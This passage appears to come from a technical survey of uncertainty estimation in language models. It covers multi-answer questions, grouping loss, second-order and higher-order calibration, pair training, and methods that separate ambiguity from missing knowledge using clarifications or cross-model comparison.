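On questions with several valid answers, low entropy would be a sign of high epistemic uncertainty, the opposite of what it means on questions with one right answer. But we usually don't know how many valid answers a question has or how likely each one is.

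### Tests with estimated answer distributions

Testing this on real questions requires an estimate of $p^*$. Tomov and colleagues started from two existing datasets: MAQA (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), whose questions each have several answers, and AmbigQA, whose questions often have more than one plausible reading.

A language model first rewrote each question to ask for a single answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" The researchers then searched 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for ones that contained both a keyword from the question and a valid answer. A second language model checked that each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, this left 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, and the researchers used those proportions as $p^*$, which has an entropy of 1.58 bits. They dropped a question if any of its valid answers had no passages,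 leaving 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

To estimate $p$, they sampled 30 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They then checked how well each method ranked the questions by epistemic uncertainty. The score is the probability that a method gives higher uncertainty to whichever of two questions has the larger KL divergence, so 0.5 is chance. They used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with one accepted answer each, as the unambiguous comparison. The scores below are for the base model Llama 3.1-8B, except for the last row, which is for an ensemble of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

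| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

No method scored above 0.65 on MAQA for any of the six models in the main comparison. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods tended to give lower uncertainty estimates when epistemic uncertainty was higher, as we would expect from the formula for equally likely answers.

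The problem was worse for larger models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often knows none of the valid answers, so a wide spread of answers usually indicates ignorance, whereas a large model knows more of them, so its spread increasingly reflects the range of valid answers to the question.

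### Is frequency in text the right distribution?

The proofs hold for any true distribution, but the experiments assume that Wikipedia's proportions are the true ones. Errors in counting probably do not explain the results, since two other large text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, gave similar distributions. Semantic entropy's score for Gemma 3-12B on MAQA was 0.55 with Wikipedia, 0.55 with RedPajama and 0.53 with the Pile. Allowing for chance variation in the Wikipedia counts lowered the score further, to as little as 0.50.

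There is also some evidence that models learn the proportions in their training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counted how often years appeared with different verb tenses in the training data of OLMo2, a family of open models. The models' associations between years and tenses followed those counts. But Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a model would reach Wikipedia's proportions with unlimited data.

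Even if models learn these proportions, the proportions may not be the right distribution of answers. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model comparing two countries may favor the one it has seen more often, regardless of which is correct. If so, frequency would be a source of error. But text frequency is somewhat correlated with human judgment. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites a 2003 study by Keller and Lapata in which the probabilities of common word pairs on the web had a rank correlation of 0.6 with people's plausibility ratings.

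The assumption matters most for a model that always gives the same valid answer. One AmbigQA question asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. Wikipedia has 188 matching passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so $p^*$ is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but its epistemic uncertainty is about 1.3 bits because the researchers assign a probability of 0.01 to valid answers that the model never gave. A model that gives a wrong name a third of the time and otherwise follows Wikipedia's proportions has a lower epistemic uncertainty, $\log_2 1.5$ or 0.58 bits, even though it makes more mistakes.

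This affects assistants in particular. Tomov and colleagues found that post-trained models' entropy fell to zero on most of the ambiguous questions, and that their average KL divergence was much higher than base models'. Some of that increase must come from models repeating one valid answer, which does not show a lack of knowledge.

We could instead define a model's ignorance as the probability it gives to invalid answers. The impossibility result would still hold. A model that splits its probability equally between two names is never wrong if both are valid and wrong half the time if only one is, but its predictive distribution is the same in both cases. The near-chance scores might not hold, though, because they depend on the distance from Wikipedia's proportions.

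Simulation avoids the need to estimate $p^*$ from text. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to generate cases in peer review, credit risk and the covert transfer of information. Each program draws a set of factors, determines the outcome from them, and writes a memo that reveals only some of the factors. Because the researchers know the rules, they can calculate the exact probability of the outcome given the memo. For one healthcare company, for example, the probability of default is 12.3%. The researchers showed 16 models 25 memos with their outcomes before each test case. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence in peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two areas. The cases have yes-or-no outcomes, so they do not cover questions with several valid answers.

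### Predicting wrong answers

Someone who asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen* mainly wants a valid answer and doesn't care how often the model would have named the other princess. Entropy is better at predicting whether an answer is valid than at ranking how far the model's probabilities are from text frequencies. In the original MAQA experiments, Yang and colleagues asked models to list all the answers to a question and used the entropy at the first token of each answer to predict errors. On factual questions, the AUROC for Qwen1.5-7B fell from 0.72 with single-answer questions to 0.64 with multi-answer ones. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.69 on both.

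*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison using 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer it, as in "When was that building constructed?", so the right response is to ask for clarification.

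The researchers tested 16 methods on five models. Their main score, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), measures how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most uncertain answers. It is 0 for withholding answers at random and 1 for withholding them in the best possible order. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
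|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when a question had several right answers or when the test included underspecified questions. Having several right answers raises the uncertainty scores. If a model knows $N$ valid answers and considers them equally likely, each has a probability of only $1/N$, so a right answer looks as uncertain as a guess. Underspecified questions have the opposite effect. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of them and usually settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A single uncertainty threshold would therefore reject many good answers to questions that have several, and accept many answers to questions that nobody could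 answer as written.

These results also suggest that the near-chance scores reported by Tomov and colleagues are due in large part to their use of text frequencies. For the assistant version of Llama 3.1-8B, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers to the multi-answer questions with an AUROC of 0.81, the same as for the single-answer ones. When Tomov and colleagues tested the same model on MAQA, semantic entropy scored only 0.54 at ranking epistemic uncertainty. Both tests used questions from MAQA, although the selection and wording differed.

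Error prediction did get worse for larger models when questions had several right answers. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65 for Llama 3.3-70B and from 0.73 to 0.62 for GPT-4.1. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that smaller models may have learned only one valid answer and repeat it, while larger ones spread their probability over several. The results for different sizes of Gemma fit this explanation. More recent models have the same problem on such questions, with the PRR of stated confidence falling from 0.625 to 0.475 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.209 for GPT-5.6.

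### Adding information about ambiguity

If uncertainty scores mislead because they do not account for ambiguity, then identifying which questions are ambiguous should improve error prediction. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* by training small neural networks to predict errors from uncertainty scores, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones. In one version, a label for each question determined which network to use. In a second, a classifier estimated the probability that the question was ambiguous, and the system weighted the two networks accordingly.

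The table shows the PRR for Qwen3-14B. Iterative prompting is a score based on how much a model's answers change when the prompt already contains other answers.

| Dataset | Uncertainty scores used | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA | All six scores | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
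| TriviaQA | All six scores | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| TriviaQA | Iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Ambiguity information helped semantic entropy even on TriviaQA, which researchers often treat as unambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a language model to label the dataset's questions, and it classified about 16% as ambiguous.

Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the labels, which is surprising because the classifier was not very accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Another likely reason is that the classifier draws on other signals from the model, which can help predict errors whether or not a question is ambiguous. The results for iterative prompting support the second explanation, since the labels did not help while the predictions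 nearly tripled the PRR.

The gain from the labels is therefore better evidence of what ambiguity information contributes. It was 0.03 to 0.05 for semantic entropy, but with all six scores together it was only 0.02 on AmbigQA and almost nothing on TriviaQA. These gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their networks' settings using the same questions they used to report results.

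## What a calibrated model may still not know

Information about ambiguity improves error prediction a little, but neither it nor calibration shows how much of a model's uncertainty comes from ignorance. A calibrated confidence only has to match the average accuracy over all the inputs that receive it, so it can be far from the true probability for every one of them.

### Grouping loss

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that gives each person in a group a 60% risk of cancer. The classifier is calibrated if 60% of the group have cancer, even if everyone in one half has it and only 20% of the other half do. In that case, 60% is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

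The grouping loss measures this error. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability for input $x$, $q(x)$ the predicted one, and $c(x)$ the average of $p^*$ over all inputs with the same prediction as $x$. If $y$ is the outcome, the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(q-y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(q-c)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-p^*)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

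Miscalibration and grouping loss are epistemic, and the irreducible loss is aleatoric. The table applies the formula to three calibrated predictions, including those for the fair coin and for the coin with two heads or two tails.

| Case | Prediction | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One-sided coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
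| Cancer risk | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

With one outcome per input, we can calculate the Brier score and the miscalibration, but not how much of the remainder is grouping loss and how much is irreducible. Splitting the inputs into subgroups gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. For example, if inputs with a confidence of 0.7 fall into two equal subgroups with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. It is higher if the probability of being correct also varies within a subgroup.

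### Hidden errors in language models

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured the model's confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy. Calibration was satisfactory for American and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

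On birth dates, the researchers detected grouping loss of only about 2% of the Brier score, and miscalibration was about 12%. But each answer was either right or wrong, so a perfect judge would have a Brier score of 0. Most of the remaining loss must therefore also be grouping loss, from differences between answers that the detected subgroups did not capture.

A model's reasoning can reveal some of these differences. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers are right, after calibrating it separately for each topic. On computer security questions, the answers that the predictor gave 70–80% confidence averaged 76.1% confidence and were right 74.7% of the time. But accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% when it had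 not. That difference accounts for about a fifth of the predictor's Brier score in this range. Calibrating for such properties of the reasoning as well as for topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks.

These studies chose their subgroups by nationality, topic or style of reasoning. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead trained a network to find kinds of input on which a model is overconfident or underconfident. They tested twelve language models on four benchmarks. Some models had about the same bias on all inputs of a benchmark, while others had large errors in opposite directions that canceled out in the overall figures.

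### Second-order calibration

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, propose that a model should also report how far the true probabilities may lie from its prediction. For a yes-or-no question, it gives a probability $q$ and a variance $v$. The model is second-order calibrated if, over all inputs with the same report,

$$\mathbb{E}[p^*(x)] = q \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Var}[p^*(x)] = v.$$

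The correct report is $q = 0.5$ for both coins, with $v = 0$ for the fair coin and $v = 0.25$ for the one-sided coin. The variance $v$ is the grouping loss for the inputs that share the report. For questions with more than two possible answers, the model reports a covariance matrix, which also describes how the true probabilities of different answers vary together.

If every question has one right answer, each true probability is 0 or 1 and the variance is always $q(1-q)$, so the calibrated probability $q$ already determines it. The variance adds information only when some outcomes can vary, as with coin tosses or questions with several valid answers.

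### Training on pairs of answers

Two tosses of the same coin can reveal the variance, which one toss cannot. The fair coin lands heads both times with probability 0.25. The one-sided coin does so with probability 0.5, which is the chance that it has heads on both sides. If the tosses were independent given what the forecaster knows, the probability of heads both times would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The covariance is the actual probability minus this product.

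| | Fair coin | One-sided coin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of two heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability of heads after seeing heads | 0.5 | 1 |

These covariances equal the variances that a second-order calibrated model should report. The reason is that tosses of a given coin are independent, so a coin with probability $p^*$ of heads gives two heads with probability $(p^*)^2$. Averaging over the coins that the forecaster cannot tell apart gives

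$$P(\text{two heads}) - P(\text{heads})^2 = \mathbb{E}[(p^*)^2] - \mathbb{E}[p^*]^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p^*).$$

Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question, for example from two experts, and train the model with the usual cross-entropy loss to predict the first answer, and then the second after seeing the first. The first answer gives the model new information only if the model can't already predict how experts answer the question, and in that case training rewards the model for using it. The researchers compare this to a student copying from a neighbor, which an expert wouldn't need to do.

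After training, the method does not need an expert. The model writes an answer, and a program feeds that answer back as if an expert had given it. The program then measures the probability that the model will give the same answer again. A large rise from the answer's original probability indicates high epistemic uncertainty.

Johnson and colleagues prove that calibration on pairs is equivalent to second-order calibration. Any model calibrated on pairs gives second-order calibrated probabilities and covariances, and every set of such estimates corresponds to exactly one calibrated prediction of pairs. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule for pairs as well as for single answers, so the reasons to expect calibration from pretraining also apply to pairs.

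The variance limits how far the predictions can be from the true probabilities. Suppose a calibrated model gives a set of coins a 50% chance of heads with a variance of at most 0.0005. At least 95% of those coins must have a true probability within $\sqrt{0.0005/0.05} = 0.1$ of 50%.

Pairs can also check a yes-or-no predictor that was trained in some other way. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two independent outcomes for the same input, coded as 0 or 1, then

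$$\mathbb{E}[(y_1 - q)(y_2 - q)] = (p^* - q)^2.$$

For the one-sided coin and $q = 0.5$, this product is always 0.25. For the fair coin it is 0.25 or −0.25 equally often, so it averages 0. Johnson and colleagues use such products to adjust a predictor's variances and obtain valid error bounds, even if the original predictor is badly calibrated.

### A test for false answers

Any one wording of a true answer may have a low probability, so the test for false answers compares the probability of an answer $y$ to question $x$ before and after the model receives that same answer:

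$$C(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x,\ \text{first answer} = y)}$$

For "heads", $C$ is 0.5/0.5 = 1 with the fair coin and 0.5/1 = 0.5 with the one-sided coin. In general, $C$ equals $\mathbb{E}[p^*]^2/\mathbb{E}[(p^*)^2]$ over the inputs that the model cannot distinguish. If the answer is impossible for a share $z$ of those inputs, $C$ is at most $1-z$, so the chance that the answer is impossible is at most $1-C$. If the model is calibrated on pairs, a system that withholds every answer with $C$ below 0.95 will give impossible answers at most 5% of the time.

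An answer is "impossible" here if the experts who supplied the training answers would never give it. If some of them share a misconception, the test does not rule that misconception out.

Johnson and colleagues tried the test on a small language model, a transformer with 19 million parameters. They trained it on randomly chosen true statements about the digits of π, with early digits appearing more often than later ones. The model had not learned digit 2,506. When asked about it, the model gave a probability of 0.0022 to the statement that the digit is spelled "S E V E N". Feeding this statement back raised its probability to 0.0236, so $C$ was 0.09. For the statement that the digit's name has five letters, $C$ was 0.28. Both values are close to the chance of guessing correctly, since one of the ten digits is seven and three of them have five-letter names (three, seven and eight).

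The researchers sampled 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below $1-C$, as the theory predicts. Filtering by this measure also allowed more answers at a given error rate than filtering by sentence probability or by agreement in meaning. But $C$ sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and for a few malformed sentences it was 10,000 or more. The researchers therefore recommend withholding answers whose $C$ is far from 1 in either direction.

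### Results on images and imitation

The researchers also used CIFAR-10H, a set of small images, each labeled by at least 50 people. The share of people who chose each label serves as the true probability, so the actual squared error of each prediction is known. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image. The table compares the variance that each method estimated with the actual squared error, both summed over classes.

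| Method | Standard: estimated | Standard: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming one right label per image | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair training, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate of its error was the same on both versions, although its actual error nearly tripled. Its networks agreed but shared the same errors. Pair training with SNGP, a network design intended to give better uncertainty estimates, gave accurate estimates on both versions. On the standard version, it labeled 94.9% of images correctly, the same as the ensemble.

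In another experiment, an 85-million-parameter transformer learned to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake. One patch of ice was unsafe, and its position varied. The experts always saw it, but the model saw it only half the time. Plain imitation would lead the model to cross at random when the patch was hidden. With the test, the system rejected those routes and kept only the ones that went around the lake, even though the training data contained no accidents.

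### More than two answers per question

The variance does not fully describe what a model doesn't know. For example, half the coins in box A land heads 25% of the time and the other half land heads 75% of the time. In box B, three quarters of the coins are fair, one eighth have two heads and one eighth have two tails. Someone who draws a coin at random from either box and cannot tell which kind it is should predict heads with probability 0.5, and the variance of the coin's chance of heads is 0.0625 in both cases.

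| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of two heads | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Probability of four heads | 0.160 | 0.172 |
| Average entropy of a coin (bits) | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Two tosses of each coin are not enough to distinguish the boxes, but four are. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any number $k$ of independent answers. A model is higher-order calibrated if it predicts the full mix of true distributions among the inputs it treats alike, such as the proportions of each kind of coin in a box.

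If the predicted mix is higher-order calibrated, the average entropy in the previous section's ensemble formula equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the inputs that receive the same prediction. The mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the true distributions for those inputs and their mean. Both equalities hold without any assumptions about how the data arose.

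The number of answers needed per question depends on the measure of uncertainty. For yes-or-no questions, two are enough if the measure is $4p(1-p)$, but entropy generally requires more. With $k$ answers, the predicted mix can still differ from the true one by up to about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so cutting this error to a tenth takes 100 times as many answers.

More answers per question also require more questions. Ahdritz and colleagues treat the $k$ answers to a question as a tally, such as three votes for yes and two for no. If $M$ different tallies are possible, then to learn their distribution to within an error $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

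$$N \ge \frac{2\,(M\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{\epsilon^2}$$

questions in each group that the model treats alike. The table gives the result for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Answers per question | Questions per group: two possible answers | Questions per group: ten possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 8,200 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 280,000 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 13 million |

The number of tallies grows linearly with $k$ for yes-or-no questions but much faster when there are many possible answers, as in free text. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and real data can require far less. On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues sorted an ordinary image classifier's predictions into 100 groups and estimated the mix in each group from 5,000 images in total. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per image, and going beyond two labels improved them significantly.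 Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or in close-up, which people recognized easily, while those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were largely blurred or ambiguous.

### Whether decisions need the variance

One objection, discussed earlier with the bet on the two coins, is that a decision-maker needs only a single calibrated probability. In *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica agrees that someone who acts only on a calibrated prediction can do no better than treat it as the true probability. But Jessica still values separate estimates of epistemic uncertainty for communicating beliefs and for finding out why a model failed.

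*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) formalizes the objection for models that predict a distribution over probabilities. It defines epistemic calibration, which requires the outcome frequency to match the mean among inputs with the same predicted distribution. Once the mean is known, the spread doesn't help predict the next outcome. Epistemic calibration is weaker than second-order calibration. For example, a forecaster who reports 50% with a variance of 0 for every one-sided coin satisfies it, although the correct variance is 0.25.

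As with the coins, the variance matters when someone can seek more information before acting. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, simulate a clinic that can refer borderline patients to a panel of specialists at a cost of 0.06 each. If $\theta$ is a patient's true probability of the condition, the gain from a referral is

$$0.5 - 2\theta(1-\theta) - 0.06.$$

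Some patients are truly ambiguous, with $\theta$ near 0.5, and referring them loses 0.06. Others belong to hidden subtypes with $\theta$ of 0.12 or 0.88, and referring them gains 0.23. The average prediction is about 0.5 for both groups, so almost nobody was referred when only the probability was calibrated. Ranking patients by uncorrected variance put them in the right order, but the variances were too small, so a clinic that required a gain of about 0.06 missed everyone who would have benefited. Calibrating both the probability and the variance came close to the best possible result.

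Ciosek and colleagues found a similar effect with real labels from crowd workers, where the task was to find items on which two new workers would disagree. Among the 5% of items each method ranked highest, second-order calibration found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items, compared with 30.9 for calibrating only the probability and 49.8 for perfect knowledge. The two tests show that a single probability is inadequate for some decisions. They don't show how common such decisions are, because the researchers designed both tests to have this property.

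The objection holds for decisions that depend only on the next outcome. But the value of a referral depends on a pair of outcomes, because $2\theta(1-\theta)$ is the chance that two independent opinions disagree. A decision-maker who can ask for a second opinion therefore needs predictions that are calibrated for pairs of outcomes, which is equivalent to second-order calibration.

### One answer per question

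The main obstacle is that most text gives only one answer to each question. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a pair predictor trained on one answer per question can estimate only total uncertainty. If trainers used each answer twice to make a pair, both coins would produce only matching pairs. The covariance would be 0.25 for both, so the fair coin would look like the one-sided coin.

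Changing the loss function does not solve this problem. Jessica describes work by Viktor Bengs and colleagues showing that, in the usual setting, no loss function makes honest reports of second-order uncertainty the best policy. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers behind higher-order calibration replies that several answers per input are available in many natural cases, such as when crowd workers label the same item or a large model generates many answers for training a smaller one. However, the large model's answers only show how well the smaller model predicts the larger one, not the truth.

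Answers collected from the web must also be independent. Two pages that copied a date from the same source will agree more often than independent pages would, so treating them as independent overstates epistemic uncertainty. Some outcomes happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a patient's health outcome, which extra labeling cannot repeat.

Johnson and colleagues expect their method to work for large models, and suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller than in pretraining. The largest transformer they tested had 85 million parameters. The later experiments by Ahdritz and colleagues used image classifiers, and those by Ciosek and colleagues used simulated data and crowd labels. The 2026 studies of hidden miscalibration used full-size language models, but with only one outcome per input. Their methods can find groups of inputs on which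 confidence is wrong, but when a question has several valid answers, they cannot separate the model's lack of knowledge from real variation in the answer.

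## Estimating the two kinds separately in language models

Most questions come with only one answer, so researchers have looked for signs of the two kinds of uncertainty in how a model behaves. They change one thing, such as the question, the choice of model, the prompt or the network's activations, and compare the predictions. What a difference means depends on what they changed. If the answers vary between versions of a question, the question was probably ambiguous, whereas variation between models suggests that at least one model may lack knowledge.

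### Rewriting the question

"Who has won the most World Series?" has two common readings. Among teams, the New York Yankees have won baseball's championship most often, and among players, Yogi Berra has. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate such readings before they measure anything. One language model writes several clarified versions of the question. The model under study answers each version repeatedly, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If $p_c$ is the distribution of answers to clarification $c$ and $\bar p$ is the average over clarifications, then

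$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(y;c)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c[H(p_c)]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

This is the standard ensemble formula with clarifications in place of models and the aleatoric and epistemic labels swapped. Disagreement in an ensemble counts as epistemic because models that had all learned the true distribution would agree. Here a single model answers every clarified version, so disagreement counts as aleatoric because it shows how much the answer depends on how the question is interpreted.

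Suppose a model always answers "Yankees" to the team version but splits evenly between Yogi Berra and Joe DiMaggio on the player version. The average distribution gives the three answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The two versions have entropies of 0 and 1 bit. Their average, 0.5 bits, is the epistemic part, and the remaining 1 bit is the aleatoric part. This makes sense because the question has two readings and the model is missing one fact about players.

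Hou and colleagues tested the aleatoric part by using it to pick out the ambiguous questions among 200 from AmbigQA. With GPT-4 writing the clarifications for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.536 for an ensemble made by varying the examples in the prompt. GPT-4's clarifications were the weak point, because many ambiguities in AmbigQA only become apparent after reading Wikipedia. With the dataset's own clarifications, the AUROC rose to 0.898.

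The epistemic part is less well justified, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it departs from the usual definition. It treats ambiguity as the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. However, a request to name one component of the fire triangle is unambiguous and still has three right answers. Because there is nothing to clarify, the formula would count a model's spread over heat, fuel and oxygen as epistemic uncertainty, even if the model matched the true distribution exactly. The opposite error occurs when a model always names the same wrong player, because the epistemic part is then zero.

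In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) keep the question unchanged and have a second model read ten answers to it. The second model classifies the cause of their disagreement as ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. For example, when asked for Canada's prime minister in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. The explanations in the answers showed that each name was correct for part of the year.

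The researchers checked these diagnoses by clarifying the questions and sampling new answers. Uncertainty fell sharply where the diagnosis was ambiguity but changed little where it was missing knowledge. The second model can also identify the missing fact, such as that a battery stores chemical energy. But the method only examines questions on which the ten answers vary, so it misses errors that the model makes every time.

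### Answers that are partly alike

Grouping answers by meaning requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. Walha and colleagues object that this loses differences of degree, such as those between an "extremely high", a "somewhat high" and a "moderate" temperature. Their spectral decomposition keeps the clarifications but replaces the groups with similarity scores.

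The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then fills a table $K$ with the similarity of every pair of answers, where 1 means identical. For $n$ answers, let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1. Their entropy is the measure of spread:

$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is therefore 1 bit for unrelated answers, 0.81 bits for answers with a similarity of 0.5, and 0 bits for identical answers. The epistemic part is the average entropy within each clarification, and the aleatoric part is the entropy of all the answers together minus that average.

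In Walha and colleagues' World Series example, a model that always answers "New York Yankees" to one version of the question and "Yogi Berra" to the other has only aleatoric uncertainty. The measured amount depends on the embeddings, though. Berra played for the Yankees, so the two answers may have fairly similar embeddings, and at a similarity of 0.5 the aleatoric part would be 0.81 bits instead of 1. Two different dates could also have similar embeddings, which would hide a real disagreement.

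The table shows the AUROC for detecting ambiguity. AmbigInst is a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions that Hou and colleagues generated with ChatGPT.

| Method | AmbigQA: Phi-4 | AmbigQA: Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst: Phi-4 | AmbigInst: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.606 | 0.559 |
| Input clarification | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| Spectral decomposition | 0.692 | 0.604 | 0.864 | 0.860 |

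The gain over input clarification was large on the artificial instructions but very small for Llama 4 Maverick on real questions. Total spectral uncertainty also predicted wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.919 for Phi-4 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.847 for semantic entropy. But semantic entropy used ten answers per question, while the two clarification methods used up to ten answers for each of up to ten clarifications, so some of their advantage may come from the extra samples. The main experiments did not test the epistemic part on its own.

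### Comparing different models

*Uncovering Confident Failures*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, describes a way to catch the consistent errors that these methods miss. *Uncovering Confident Failures* compares a model's answers with those of other models of similar size. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two answers from the model under study, $q$ an answer from another model, and $s$ a similarity between 0 and 1. The definitions are

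$$\text{aleatoric} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r,r')], \qquad \text{epistemic} = \mathbb{E}[s(r,r')] - \mathbb{E}[s(r,q)].$$

The epistemic part is high when a model's answers are more similar to each other than to the other models' answers. The table shows some simple cases, where two answers have similarity 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise.

| Model under study | Other models | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
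|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | Always right | 0 | 1 |
| Always wrong | Always the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| Right half the time, otherwise one wrong answer | Always right | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always "Yankees" | Half always "Yankees", half always "Yogi Berra" | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Yankees" or "Yogi Berra" equally often | The same mixture | 0.5 | 0 |

The last two rows are for the World Series question. Input clarification attributes all the uncertainty to the question in both rows, provided that the models reliably answer both readings correctly. Comparing models does the same only if every model switches between the readings. If each model sticks to one reading, as models usually did with underspecified questions in the tests described earlier, comparing models counts the ambiguity as epistemic.

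The third row shows a more basic problem. The question has one right answer and the model is guessing, so all of its uncertainty is epistemic, but the formula calls it aleatoric. The measure therefore detects epistemic uncertainty when predictions are confident but disagree, and misses it when the predictions themselves are uncertain. This fits the results in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, where the epistemic part separated right from wrong answers best when a model's own answers agreed, and did so less well the more they varied.

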